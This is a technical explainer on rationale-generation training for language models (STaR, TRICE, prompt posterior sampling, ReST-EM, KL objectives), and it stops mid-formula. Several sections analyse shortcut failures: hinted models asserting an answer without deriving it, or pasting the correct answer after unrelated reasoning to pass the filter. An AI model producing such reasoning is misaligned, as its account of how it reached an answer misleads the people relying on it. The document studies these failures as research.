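For long rationales, it is hard to guarantee a B small enough to be useful. If the ratio can reach 1.1 at each token, it can reach about 190 million over 200 tokens. With STaR's greedy decoding, no finite B exists, because q = 0 for every hinted rationale but one.

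With random sampling, a developer could correct STaR's mixture by keeping each accepted rationale, hinted or not, with probability

π0 / (π0 + (1 − Z)q)

This never exceeds 1 and restores the posterior exactly. But the average yield is then Z rationales per question, the same as from the unaided attempts alone.

### A hint that favours a shortcut

Zelikman and colleagues describe a recurring failure in STaR's rationales for CommonsenseQA, in which the final answer is right but the rationale contains no reason for it. The model generates a claim that the answer must have some property mentioned in the question, a claim that the chosen option has it, and the conclusion that this option is correct.

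Suppose a model answers five-option questions either by writing a real derivation or by asserting an option without one. Without a hint, it writes a derivation 90% of the time and gets 40% of those right. The other 10% of the time it asserts an option, which is a guess and is right 20% of the time. When the prompt includes the correct option, the model can easily produce an acceptable response by asserting that option.

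| | Correct derivation | Correct assertion | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without hint, π0 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.62 |
| With hint, q | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Weight, π0/q | 0.80 | 0.04 | – |

The hint makes correct derivations slightly more common and correct assertions 25 times as common. The next table assumes that training changes only how often the learner uses each kind of rationale, and that on new questions derivations are still right 40% of the time and assertions 20%.

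| Training data | Share of assertions | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 10% | 38.0% |
| Accepted unaided attempts | 5% | 38.9% |
| Accepted hinted attempts, weighted by π0/q | 5% | 38.9% |
| STaR's unweighted mixture | 34% | 33.2% |
| Accepted hinted attempts, unweighted | 53% | 29.5% |

Rationales that assert the answer without deriving it pass the filter because the hint supplies the answer. New questions come without a hint, so a model trained on these rationales learns to guess. Fitting them also moves the model further from the base model than fitting the posterior would. The KL divergence from the accepted hinted rationales to the base model is 1.85 nats, compared with 0.97 for the posterior.

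Weighting solves the problem here with a reasonable number of draws. B is 0.8, so exact rejection keeps 475 of every 1,000 hinted draws, while filtering keeps 380 of every 1,000 unaided attempts.

The main reason for using hints, which the example leaves out, is that a derivation for a question the model could never solve may teach it something new. Unweighted training also emphasizes such text heavily. Zelikman and colleagues point out that the rationales the model writes without hints are the ones it is most confident about, so they give a weaker gradient signal than the hinted ones, at least in the first round. The weight π0/q would suppress unfamiliar text whether it is a shortcut or a useful new method.

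### How much hints helped STaR

Hints helped most clearly with addition problems. After one round of training with hints, accuracy on two-digit sums rose from less than 1% to 32%. Without hints, the model generally did badly on sums of a given length until it had learned the next shorter length. Filtering by the answer suits addition because wrong working usually leads to a wrong sum, although Zelikman and colleagues say this is less reliable when the model can see the correct sum.

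On CommonsenseQA, hints raised accuracy from 68.8% to 72.5%, a difference of about 45 questions. The gain was larger when the prompt contained no worked examples during fine-tuning, from 60.9% to 69.9%. For the final model, hints led to correct answers on about 39% of the questions answered incorrectly without them, and hinted rationales made up about a tenth of the training set.

GSM8K barely tested the idea, because hints led the model to the correct answer on less than 1% of the questions it had failed. Knowing the final number seems to have done little to help this 6-billion-parameter model find the steps. Accuracy was 10.1% without hints and 10.7% with them, a difference of about eight questions, and the run with hints had ten more rounds.

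An alternative to showing the model the answer is to sample more randomly, which would keep the rationales closer to the posterior. Zelikman and colleagues tried temperatures of 0.5 and 0.7 and got worse models than with greedy decoding and no hints. They attribute this to correct answers reached by incorrect reasoning, which eventually turned the model's working on addition problems into meaningless text. The posterior includes flawed rationales, so sampling from it correctly doesn't remove them. Phan and colleagues, who sampled a stronger model at temperature 1, also saw correct answers with incorrect reasoning, but performance still improved on most tasks.

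### Always showing the answer

Lee and colleagues drop the unaided attempt. In their method, prompt posterior sampling, the model sees the correct answer every time, and the developer keeps the rationales that end in it. Despite the name, the samples come from q, not from the posterior. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that showing the model the answer creates a mismatch between training and use.

The justification given for the approach is a lower bound on accuracy that holds for any proposal but is tight only when the proposal matches the learner. In the two-rationale example, the bound is −0.76 at the start of training, when the true accuracy is 0.38. So we need experiments to tell whether the method works.

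The experiments use two Llama and three Qwen models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Each model reads a response or a summary, writes an evaluation and predicts the score that human raters gave. Five of the nine scoring metrics come from HelpSteer2 (rated from 0 to 4) and four from Summarize from Feedback (rated from 1 to 7). Training ran for five iterations on 2,000 examples, and results are averaged over three runs.

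| Best method | HelpSteer2 | Summarize from Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt posterior sampling | 22 | 15 |
| STaR | 3 | 4 |
| Tie | 0 | 1 |

STaR kept more training data but usually did worse, which Lee and colleagues attribute to the quality of the rationales. Filtering a single unaided attempt did much worse than either method on most metrics. In tests with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, allowing up to five unaided attempts did not close the gap. A less explicit hint lowered accuracy in these tests but did not change the ranking.

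The advantage over STaR is consistent but often small. Its median over the 45 comparisons is about one percentage point, although it reaches 12 points for the largest Qwen model on coherence. Lee and colleagues report p-values below 0.01 and about 0.02 for the two datasets. But the comparisons share models and data, so they are not independent, and each compares the methods' highest test accuracies over the iterations.

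Training on rationales written with the answer in view improves agreement with raters much more than unaided filtering does, but some of that extra gain may have little to do with reasoning. On summary coherence, the largest Qwen model agreed with the raters 5.1% of the time before training, 5.3% after unaided filtering and 73.0% after training with the answer always shown. If a model rarely gives the score that raters usually choose, filtering its own attempts discards most examples with that score, while showing it the answer keeps them. The model can then improve a great deal just by learning which scores are common. A baseline that always predicts the most common score would show how much of the gain this explains.

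### Replacing hinted rationales with unaided ones

Phan and colleagues use hints only to get started. Their method, TRICE, uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, which approaches a distribution by repeatedly updating stored samples.

1. For each question, store one rationale written with a hint.
2. Each time the question comes up, draw a new rationale from the current model without the hint.
3. If the new rationale ends in the correct answer, store it in place of the old one. If not, keep the old one.
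4. Train on the stored rationale, provided that it is correct.

This avoids the ratio π0/q. If the model stayed fixed, the first successful unaided attempt would be an exact posterior sample, and a hinted rationale would still be stored after t visits with probability (1 − Z)^t. In the two-rationale example, assertions would fall from 53% of accepted hinted rationales to about 10% after five visits. At an acceptance rate of 5%, though, 77% of the hinted rationales would remain after five visits, so the correction is slowest on hard questions. The model also changes during training, which changes the posterior that the stored rationales are meant to follow.

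In the full version of TRICE, failed attempts also contribute to the gradient, which makes it less noisy. Phan and colleagues tested the method on PaLM 2-M, a medium-sized Google model. They trained only a set of vectors placed before the prompt and left the model's weights unchanged. The table gives accuracy with greedy decoding when the model generated the initial worked examples.

| Method | BIG-Bench Hard (27 tasks) | GSM8K |
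|---|---|---|
| STaR | 62.0% | 53.5% |
| Rejection sampling, four attempts | 64.6% | 77.9% |
| TRICE without failed attempts | 67.8% | 72.8% |
| TRICE | 72.8% | 74.7% |

Plain rejection sampling, which never uses a hint, did best on GSM8K in Phan and colleagues' own results, although they conclude that TRICE outperforms it. On BIG-Bench Hard, almost half of TRICE's advantage over STaR came from using failed attempts.

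STaR's low scores are also weak evidence about the missing weight. The model trained for many steps on one fixed set of rationales, and on 19 of the 27 tasks it learned to reproduce them almost word for word. Greedy decoding then generated the same rationales in the next round. Most of these tasks had only 150 training questions, which makes memorisation easy.

### Training the hinted model

A developer can also train the hinted model to imitate the posterior. *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (2023) proposes training a model to sample the reasoning between a question and its answer, then using the samples as fine-tuning data. Before settling on TRICE, Phan and colleagues tried training a hinted model alongside the learner and weighting its rationales by π_θ/q, but they ran into two problems.

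The rationales sometimes shrank to nothing. At most tokens the ratio π_θ/q is slightly below 1, and rare large values bring the average up to 1. If the sample misses those values, a rationale's weight, which is the product of its token ratios, shrinks as the rationale gets longer. If the log-ratio averages −0.01 nats per token, a typical 100-token rationale has a weight of 0.37 and a typical 1,000-token one has a weight of 0.00005. Short rationales therefore dominate, and both models learn to write even shorter ones.

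Careful tuning could prevent this, but then the hinted model learned to imitate the unaided model's reasoning almost to the end and paste in the correct answer, whether or not it followed from the reasoning. In one run, the KL divergence between the hinted and unaided models was 0.61 nats for the reasoning and 42.5 nats for the final-answer section. An exact weight would make such a rationale negligible. But the method divides each weight by the sum of the weights for the same question, so if every sample contains a pasted answer, the samples can still count fully even when all their original weights are tiny.

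Zhou and colleagues ran into a similar problem in pilot experiments. They were training the hinted model with reverse KL, which uses that model's own samples, and it leaked the answer into its reasoning. They switched to forward KL, which trains the hinted model on reasoning written without a hint, weighted by how often that reasoning leads to a correct answer. This is rejection-sampling fine-tuning of the proposal, except that the hint is in the prompt.

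Their weight for a finished rationale has two factors:

(π_θ(z|x) / q(z|x,a))^(1/|z|) · P(correct answer | x, z)

where |z| is the number of tokens. The exponent replaces the full ratio with the geometric mean of the per-token ratios, because the full ratio varies too much over thousands of tokens. They also found that the log of the full ratio depended strongly on length.

Per-token weighting reduces the variance but removes most of the correction. If two 1,000-token rationales have log-ratios of −10 and −30, their exact weights differ by a factor of about 500 million, but their per-token weights differ by only 2%. In the two-rationale example, with 100 tokens per rationale, per-token weighting would lower the share of assertions only from 53% to 52%.

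The second factor does not guard against leaks either, because a rationale that states the answer makes a correct final answer very likely. Any protection from shortcuts must therefore come mostly from how the hinted model learned to write.

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned an initial reasoning model and a hinted model separately on about 17,000 mathematics and programming problems with reasoning written by stronger models. The hinted model then wrote eight rationales per problem. They trained the final model for one round on the highest-weighted rationale for each problem, mixed with the original data. The results for Qwen3-4B-Base are two averages, one over five mathematics benchmarks and one over five other tests, mainly of programming and science.

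| Training data | Mathematics | Other tests |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger models' reasoning only | 51.4% | 40.4% |
| With rationales written without a hint | 48.2% | 37.8% |
| With rationales written from a hint | 55.7% | 46.1% |

Removing the hint lowered the mathematics score by 7.5 points. Compared with the baseline in the first row, which used no self-generated rationales, adding rationales written with the hint raised the score by 4.4 points, while adding rationales written without it lowered the score by 3.2. The ablation therefore compares a helpful addition with a harmful one, and it doesn't show why the rationales written without the hint were harmful.

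Zhou and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment that is closer to the theory. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 problems using only the hinted model's rationales, and they used all eight with their weights. Average mathematics accuracy was 45.4%, compared with 40.4% for training on the stronger models' reasoning for the same problems. Part of the gain may come from the larger set of the stronger models' reasoning, which the hinted model had been trained on.

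### Why judging tasks may not predict results in mathematics

Lee and colleagues chose judging tasks because they expected hints to work well there. A human score carries a lot of information about what the evaluation should say, and the base models don't know how the raters score, even when given the same written criteria. Without fine-tuning, GPT-5.2, a much more capable general model, correctly predicted the helpfulness scores of summaries only 12.4% of the time, less than the one in seven expected from random guessing on a seven-point scale.

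In this setting, explaining a known score is close to the skill the learner needs. A model told that a response scored 4 out of 4 can look for the response's merits, which are also there to find when the score is unknown. In mathematics, knowing the final number helps much less in finding the steps that lead to it. The hinted model can write a faulty derivation, end with the number it was given and pass the filter. Lee and colleagues do not expect the final answer to be much help for complex mathematics, which fits STaR's results on GSM8K.

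The gains that Zhou and colleagues report seem to contradict this, but their hints may contain more than a final answer. In their prompt templates, they describe the answer as a written solution, and in one they ask for the steps needed to reach the conclusion. Expanding a worked solution into a longer line of reasoning is much easier than reconstructing the steps from a number. Giving the same hinted model either the full solution or only the final answer would show which one the mathematics results depend on.

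## Where does the target go when sampling, filtering and training are repeated?

STaR, ReST-EM and RAFT run in rounds. From the second round on, the candidates come from a model already trained on filtered responses, which replaces the base model in the definition of the target. How far the target moves depends mainly on the type of reward.

### The sequence of targets

Suppose the learner fits its target perfectly in every round and the developer always samples at temperature 1. Write π_k for the model after k rounds and w(y) for the weight that the filter gives a response. Each round multiplies the current probabilities by w and renormalises, so π_k is proportional to

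π0(y) · w(y)^k

With a verifier, w is 0 or 1, so raising it to a power changes nothing. The first round reaches the base model's distribution restricted to accepted responses. Every later round accepts everything the learner writes, so the distribution stays the same. This requires a deterministic verifier, one that always gives the same verdict on the same response. If random timing makes a program pass its tests only 90% of the time, its weight is 0.9, and after five rounds its probability relative to a program that always passes has fallen by 41%.

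When a graded reward is used directly as the weight, the target changes every round. The table shows this for three responses with base probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

| Round | Reward 0.2 | Reward 0.5 | Reward 1.0 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 0.002 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.96 |

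The middle response's probability rises at first and then falls, because its reward is above the base model's average but not above that of later models. An exponential tilt behaves the same way. Since exp(r/β) to the power k is exp(kr/β), k rounds at tilt temperature β are equivalent to one round at β/k. The number of rounds is therefore part of the objective, and stopping after two rounds trains the model towards a different distribution than stopping after five.

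The effects of filters that rank responses also compound over repeated rounds. With no ties, best-of-n turns F, the share of responses scoring below a given level, into F^n. A second round turns this into F^(n²), so five rounds of best-of-4 give the same distribution as one round of best-of-1,024. A fixed score threshold acts as a verifier, so the target stops moving after one round. Singh and colleagues point out that ReST, the method they adapted, raises its threshold from one training step to the next, which makes no difference when rewards are only 0 or 1.

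The sequence of weaker tilts that Xiong and colleagues propose is attractive because it can require fewer draws than a single strong tilt. In the earlier example with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, exact rejection sampling at β = 0.5 takes 26 draws per accepted response. Two rounds at β = 1 reach the same target with 6.1 draws per accepted response in the first round and 4.3 in the second, but any error in fitting the model after the first round carries over into the second.

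The effect of a decoding temperature below 1 also compounds, and it moves the target even with a verifier. If one single-token correct response is twice as probable as another, sampling at temperature 0.7 raises the ratio to 2.7 after one round, 4.1 after two and 7.5 after three. ReST-EM samples at 0.7 and considers only the 40 most probable tokens at each step. The effect is harder to calculate for long responses because temperature acts on each token separately, but repeated rounds still favour whatever is already probable under the model.

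### Restarting from the original model

The target depends on which model generates the training responses. STaR and ReST-EM fine-tune the base model in every round, but they sample the responses from the latest model, so the target still changes. In the three-response example, a developer who restarts from the base model in round two and fits the data perfectly still ends up with 0.12, 0.38 and 0.50. To get the first target back, the developer would have to sample from the base model or reweight the samples.

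Restarting matters when training is too short for a perfect fit, because a restarted model keeps more of the base model's behaviour. Singh and colleagues compared restarting with continuing by training PaLM 2-S*, a Google model for code, on APPS programming problems. Both gave similar accuracy on APPS, but restarting did substantially better on HumanEval, a programming benchmark not used in training.

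### Why accuracy keeps rising with a verifier

If the first round worked perfectly, the trained model would always correctly answer every training prompt that the base model can ever solve. In ReST-EM, accuracy on the training problems instead rose roughly linearly with the number of rounds.

Imperfect fit is part of the explanation. After one gradient step in the four-response example, accuracy was 0.64 and response 2 was 2.40 times as probable as response 3. If the developer draws new samples from this learner and takes another step, accuracy rises to 0.74 and the ratio to 2.79. The second round's target keeps the learner's ratio of 2.40, so later rounds do not correct the drift.

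When each round restarts from the base model, imperfect fit explains less of the improvement between rounds, since training equally long on similar data should give a similar result. But STaR trains longer each round. By default, Zelikman and colleagues use 40 training steps in the first round and 20% more in each later round than in the one before, reaching about 616 steps in round 16. Some of the improvement may therefore come from longer training, and a fair control would train for just as long on the first round's data.

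Learning also carries over between prompts. Suppose the base model solves a hard problem 0.5% of the time. With 32 draws, the chance of at least one correct response is 15%. If training on other problems raises the success rate to 5%, that chance rises to 81%, and the problem probably enters the training set in the next round. In ReST-EM, the model produced at least one correct response for about 5,000 of the 7,500 training problems in MATH, a set of competition problems, leaving about 2,500 that later rounds could add. Zelikman and colleagues observe that STaR without hints stops improving when no new problems enter this way.

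This transfer also changes the target. The learner's correct responses to the hard problem may now use a method it learned elsewhere, which the base model would almost never have applied to this problem. The new target can therefore include useful responses that had negligible probability under the original one.

### The expectation-maximisation reading

Expectation-maximisation (EM) explains why moving the target can be a sound procedure. It is a method for maximising a probability that involves something unobserved, which here is the response that leads to success. Write J(θ) for the learner's expected reward on a prompt, which for a verifier is its accuracy. For any distribution q over responses with positive reward,

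log J(θ) ≥ E_q[log r(y)] − KL(q || π_θ)

Singh and colleagues, building on work by Dayan and Hinton from 1997, derive ReST-EM by raising the right-hand side in two alternating steps.

1. In the E-step, hold θ fixed and choose q. The best choice is π_θ(y) · r(y) / J(θ), the current learner reweighted by reward, and it makes the two sides equal. Sampling and filtering draw from this distribution.
2. In the M-step, hold q fixed and change θ to minimise KL(q || π_θ), the forward KL. Fine-tuning does this.

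The two sides are equal when the M-step begins, so any reduction in the forward KL raises log J by at least the same amount. This holds even if the M-step stops early.

Lee and colleagues prove a related bound on J itself, using the fact that x ≥ 1 + log x for every positive x (the curve log x lies below its tangent at x = 1, which is x − 1). Let q be the distribution that the samples come from, and suppose it can produce every accepted response. Then

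J(θ) = E_q[r(y) · π_θ(y)/q(y)]

≥ E_q[r(y) · (1 + log(π_θ(y)/q(y)))]

= E_q[r(y) log π_θ(y)] + C

where C = E_q[r(y)(1 − log q(y))] does not depend on θ. If q misses some accepted responses, the first line becomes an inequality in the same direction and the bound still holds. The floor under accuracy derived earlier is the case where q is the base model. When q is instead the previous round's model, the floor starts at that model's actual expected reward, so raising it by maximum likelihood guarantees an improvement. In the second step of the four-response example, the bound guarantees an accuracy of 0.731, and the actual figure is 0.740. Hinted samples carry no such guarantee, because their floor can start well below the true accuracy.

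The two bounds weight prompts differently. Summing the bound on J over prompts weights each prompt by its current acceptance rate, as pooled filtering does, and keeps average accuracy from falling. Summing the bound on log J weights prompts equally and keeps the average of log J from falling. The earlier example with one shared parameter shows that these two objectives can conflict.

Both guarantees assume unlimited samples and cover only the training prompts. They also require the new model to fit the current target better than the previous model did. Restarting from the base model improves transfer but weakens the guarantees, because a short training run may not achieve that better fit.

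### When does STaR converge to correct reasoning?

EM guarantees more right answers, but the reasoning behind them could still be wrong. Chang, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *RL-STaR*, prove that under certain conditions the wrong steps disappear too, even though the filter checks only the answer. They describe a solution as a chain of N steps, each leading to one of M possible states. For example, 1+2+3+4 becomes 3+3+4, then 6+4, then 10. They assume that

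- each step depends only on the state just before it (the Markov assumption);
- at step n, the model behaves like a mixture of a perfect reasoner, with weight δ_n, and a uniform guess among the M states;
- training reproduces the frequency of every step in the accepted solutions exactly;
- all solutions have the same number of steps, and there are no hints.

If every δ_n starts above zero, all of them rise in every round and approach 1. Accuracy then approaches 100%, and solutions with wrong steps vanish from the training data. If exactly one step starts as a pure guess, the loop can still improve it. If two or more steps start as pure guesses, the loop changes nothing, because a right answer carries no information about which steps were right.

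Under these assumptions, accuracy is [1 + (M − 1) · δ_1 · … · δ_N]/M. With eight states, three steps and δ = 0.2 at each step, the update formula gives an accuracy of 13% for the base model and 14%, 19%, 39%, 85% and 99.7% after rounds one to five. The first round gains only one point, so a developer who stopped there would miss nearly all the improvement.

The rise is gradual because, under the Markov assumption, the model can't look back at the question and so can't represent the filtered distribution. With a perfect fit, reaching a verifier target takes only one round, as shown earlier. Suppose a solution has two steps with two states each, and the model takes the correct step 75% of the time. A wrong first step followed by a wrong second step leads back to the right answer, so one in ten accepted solutions contains two errors that cancel. The table compares a Markov model with one that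 reads everything written so far.

| Round | Markov: accuracy | Markov: accepted solutions with errors | Full context: accuracy | Full context: accepted solutions with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.5% | 10% | 62.5% | 10% |
| 1 | 82.0% | 1.2% | 100% | 10% |
| 2 | 97.6% | 0.02% | 100% | 10% |

The full-context model learns to follow a wrong first step with the particular wrong second step that still leads to the correct answer. Chang and colleagues acknowledge this, showing that without the Markov assumption the training set in their two-step example stops changing after the first round and the flawed solutions stay in it. Language models do read the whole context, but Chang and colleagues argue that these models rely mostly on recent steps, so real behaviour probably lies between the two columns.

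The assumption about guessing is at least as important. It requires the correct step to be more probable than any wrong one, which rules out systematic mistakes. Suppose the model in the two-step example takes the wrong step 75% of the time at both steps. Its accuracy is still 62.5%, but 90% of its accepted solutions contain two errors. The Markov model's accuracy again approaches 100%, but nearly every solution now has both steps wrong.

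The experiments in *RL-STaR* provide little evidence about how real models behave, because Chang and colleagues changed the models to fit the theory. They took GPT-2, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Phi-3-mini, reset the weights, pre-trained the models on artificial solutions with a chosen error rate, hid all but the latest step and allowed only valid states as output. On tasks such as converting decimal numbers to binary, accuracy roughly followed the predicted curves but rose faster. It also rose somewhat when two steps started as pure guesses, where the theory predicts no change. They attribute both differences to the models putting extra probability on the most frequent steps. They sampled at temperature 0.5 by default, and lower temperatures sped up convergence, which fits the compounding effect described above.

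### How rare correct responses disappear

With a verifier and unlimited samples, a correct response keeps the same share of the target in every round, but with finite samples the share fluctuates, and if it reaches zero it stays there.

Suppose one solution makes up 10% of the correct responses to a prompt, the developer keeps ten accepted responses per round (the limit in ReST-EM), and the learner reproduces their frequencies exactly. The chance that the solution is missing from the first ten is 0.9^10, or 35%. If it appears, its new share might be 10% or 20%, and it could still be lost in the next round.

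| Accepted responses | Chance that the solution is lost |
|---|---|
| One round of 10 | 35% |
| Two rounds of 10 | 51% |
| Three rounds of 10 | 60% |
| One round of 30 from the base model | 4% |

Over many rounds, the chance that this solution is lost approaches 90%, and in the other 10% of cases it displaces all the others. Population geneticists call this process genetic drift. With K accepted responses per round, the chance that two random correct responses use different solutions is multiplied on average by 1 − 1/K each round. For K = 10, it takes between six and seven rounds to halve.

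Real learners lose solutions more slowly than this, because training on one solution also makes similar ones more probable. Restarting from the base model also helps, since a learner that has not fully fitted its pool still gives some probability to responses the pool lacks.

### What happened round by round

The most direct evidence on whether new rounds are worthwhile comes from ReST-EM. Singh and colleagues trained PaLM 2-L, a large Google model, on MATH and measured its accuracy on the test problems.

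| Training | Samples per problem | MATH test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One round with three times the samples | 96 | 40.3% |
| Two rounds | 64 | 41.0% |
| Three rounds | 96 | 41.9% |

Sampling from an improved model therefore gave slightly better results than drawing more samples from the base model. But the 1.6-point advantage comes from single runs. In another experiment by Singh and colleagues, accuracy fell slightly when they doubled the number of training questions from 2,000 to 4,000, which they take as a sign of variance between runs. They did not have the resources to repeat the training.

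On APPS, most of the gain came in the first round, and further rounds lowered accuracy on both APPS and HumanEval. Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting, because APPS has only 2,342 training problems. Training accuracy kept rising, so the fall in test accuracy doesn't contradict the EM guarantee.

They measured pass@k for PaLM 2-L but did not count distinct solutions. The trained model beat the base model at every k they plotted, usually by the most at k = 1. Majority-vote accuracy over 64 samples also rose, from 44.0% to 48.8% on MATH. Any loss of variety was therefore too small to cancel the gain in accuracy at these sample sizes. However, pass@k can rise while the number of solution methods falls, so these figures can't rule out the drift described above.

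In 2026, Lee and colleagues ran five rounds on their judging tasks, continuing from the previous model each time instead of restarting. With STaR or with the answer always shown, test accuracy rose over the rounds and then levelled off. With a single unaided attempt per question, even the best of the five rounds was less accurate than the untrained model in 9 of the 45 combinations of model and scoring metric. More attempts per question often helped. For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the best accuracy at scoring complexity was 22.7% with one attempt and 40.4% with up to five. They tracked the length of the rationales but not their diversity. Length increased in some cases and decreased in others while accuracy improved, so it doesn't clearly show what the extra rounds changed.

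### Holding the first target fixed

A developer can sample from the improved learner and keep the target fixed by giving each response y the importance weight p(y)/π_θ(y), where p is the target defined by the original base model. In the three-response example, once the learner has reached the first target, all three responses have a weight of 1, so training on the weighted samples leaves it unchanged. Weighting by the reward again would move it to the second target.

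The weight also corrects the drift between correct responses. After one step in the four-response example, responses 2 and 3 have weights of 1.48 and 1.78, and the larger weight on response 3 moves the ratio back towards 2 to 1.

Rare responses remain difficult. If the target gives a response a probability of 1% and the learner gives it 0.01%, its weight is 100, but it appears only once in 10,000 draws on average. The gradient is correct on average, but most batches don't contain the response, and a batch that does produces a suddenly large update. Kruszewski and colleagues found training unstable without a limit on the weights, so they subtract 1 from each weight as a baseline and cap the result at 10. In the example above, the cap reduces 99 to 10, which removes about nine tenths of the correction. They also found that estimating Z from the four responses they already sampled per prompt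 worked about as well as using 128 separate draws from the base model.

They tested the method on theorem proving in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. After 200 training steps, each on newly sampled proofs, pass@1 rose from 55.3% to 61.8% and pass@256 from 86.5% to 88.0%. The gain in pass@256 is three of the 200 test problems, too few to show that coverage improved, but there is no sign that the model lost proofs it could find before.

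## How does this objective differ from the one reinforcement learning optimises?

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has the same target as rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the reward-tilted distribution p. Reinforcement learning minimises the reverse KL divergence between the learner and p, while rejection-sampling fine-tuning minimises the forward KL divergence. These divergences can rank imperfect models differently. If the penalty is zero, reinforcement learning no longer has a single target.

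### The reverse-KL identity

Plain reinforcement learning maximises expected reward. With language models, developers often subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model:

J_β(θ) = E_πθ[r(y)] − β KL(π_θ || π0)

Rearranging the definition of p gives the reward of each response:

r(y) = β log Z + β log p(y) − β log π0(y)

Averaging this over the learner gives the expected reward. The penalty is β times the average of log π_θ(y) − log π0(y), so subtracting it cancels the π0 terms and leaves

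J_β(θ) = β log Z − β KL(π_θ || p)

Z doesn't depend on θ, so maximising the penalised reward is the same as minimising the reverse KL to p. The penalty coefficient is the tilt temperature.

Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues give this proof in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2022). They note that Ziegler and colleagues mentioned the optimal distribution in 2019 but did not derive it.

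The penalised reward contains log π_θ, so it changes with the learner, which adds a term to the policy gradient. That term, −β E_πθ[∇log π_θ(y)], is zero because the learner's probabilities always sum to 1, so standard policy-gradient software works without modification.

When the samples come from the learner, the forward-KL gradient also resembles a policy gradient with p/π_θ as the reward. But training can't be maximising the average of p/π_θ, because that average is always 1 when the learner covers the target. Korbak and colleagues make the same point by showing that the extra term doesn't vanish in this case.

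Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the base model as a prior, exp(r/β) as evidence and p as the posterior. They separate choosing a target distribution from approximating it. A model can perform poorly because the target was wrong or because training approximated it badly. Researchers disagree about which explains the loss of diversity in reinforcement learning.

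### Two learners ranked in opposite orders

Suppose a base model gives three responses probabilities of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.50, and a verifier accepts the first two. With β = 0.218, the target is (0.495, 0.495, 0.01). Learner A has probabilities (0.35, 0.35, 0.30), so it gives both correct responses equally often but is wrong 30% of the time. Learner B has (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), so it is right 99% of the time but almost always gives the first response.

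| | Accuracy | KL to base model | Penalised reward | Reverse KL to p | Forward KL to p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner A | 0.70 | 0.08 | 0.682 | 0.78 | 0.31 |
| Learner B | 0.99 | 1.27 | 0.714 | 0.63 | 1.59 |
| Target | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.851 | 0 | 0 |

B scores better under the reinforcement learning objective, and A scores better under the filtered objective. The identity holds in each row. For B, 0.851 − 0.218 × 0.63 = 0.714.

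The gradients show where the preferences come from. For a learner with one logit per response, a step down the forward KL changes logit k in proportion to p(k) − π_θ(k), as in the earlier four-response example. A step down the reverse KL changes it in proportion to

π_θ(k) · [log(p(k)/π_θ(k)) + KL(π_θ || p)]

| | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Learner A, wrong response | −0.29 | −0.79 |
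| Learner B, neglected correct response | +0.49 | +0.05 |

Reverse KL lowers the probability of A's wrong response more strongly. It only slightly raises the probability of B's neglected response, because the factor π_θ(k) makes the update small for any response the learner rarely writes. The penalised reward also multiplies the reverse-KL update by β, which reduces it from 0.05 to 0.01.

The neglected response matters when a developer can sample many attempts and check them. Suppose the two correct responses represent two methods, half of a set of new problems can be solved only by the first method and half only by the second, and each learner still uses each method with the same probability as before.

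| Attempts per problem | Learner A solves | Learner B solves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 50% |
| 2 | 58% | 51% |
| 4 | 82% | 52% |
| 16 | 99.9% | 57% |

B is better with one attempt and worse with two or more. Pass@1 therefore rewards precision, while pass@k at large k rewards coverage.

### When the direction stops mattering

Both divergences are zero only when the learner equals p, so a learner that can represent p exactly has the same optimum under either. They also agree near the target, where both are approximately

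½ Σ (π_θ(y) − p(y))² / p(y)

The direction of the KL divergence therefore matters only while the learner is still far from p, or if it can't get close. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two kinds of learner. When the learner is a Gaussian, which has only one peak, reverse KL concentrates it on part of the target and forward KL stretches it across the whole, as textbooks describe. A learner with a separate probability for each outcome ends up close to the target under either direction.

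A two-token example shows how large the difference can be for a restricted learner. The target gives the correct responses, AA and BB, probability 0.495 each, and the wrong ones, AB and BA, 0.005 each. The learner has to choose the second token independently of the first. Choosing A half the time in each position minimises forward KL, but the response is then correct only 50% of the time. Choosing one token, say A, about 99% of the time in each position minimises reverse KL. The response is then correct 97.8% of the time but is almost never BB.

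Language models condition on earlier tokens, so in principle they can represent such a target. In practice, one set of parameters has to fit thousands of prompts, and training stops long before convergence. Either limit can cause models trained with the two divergences to differ.

### Reinforcement learning without a penalty

For every β above zero, p is the only optimum. At β = 0 the objective is accuracy alone, so every distribution over correct responses scores 1, whether it keeps the base model's proportions or repeats a single response.

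The training path determines which of these optima the learner reaches. In the four-response example, the policy gradient kept increasing the more probable correct response's lead. If two correct responses start equally probable, the exact gradient keeps them equal, but with sampled gradients one of them soon becomes more probable by chance.

A very small penalty makes p the unique optimum again, but the penalised reward can be almost as high for a model far from p. Suppose p gives two correct responses probability 1/2 each, and β is 0.001. A model that always writes the same one loses only β log 2, or about 0.0007, in penalised reward. An accuracy gain of 0.1 percentage points would more than offset this loss, yet the model's forward KL to p would be infinite.

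With graded rewards and no penalty, the optimum puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and stress that neither better exploration nor a perfect reward would prevent it.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise attributes collapse to the expected-reward objective, and describes the KL penalty as an opposing force that needs careful tuning. The proposed remedy divides each outcome's reward by its current probability under the learner. If the developer holds this divisor fixed when taking the gradient, the average update becomes

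Σ r(y) ∇log π_θ(y)

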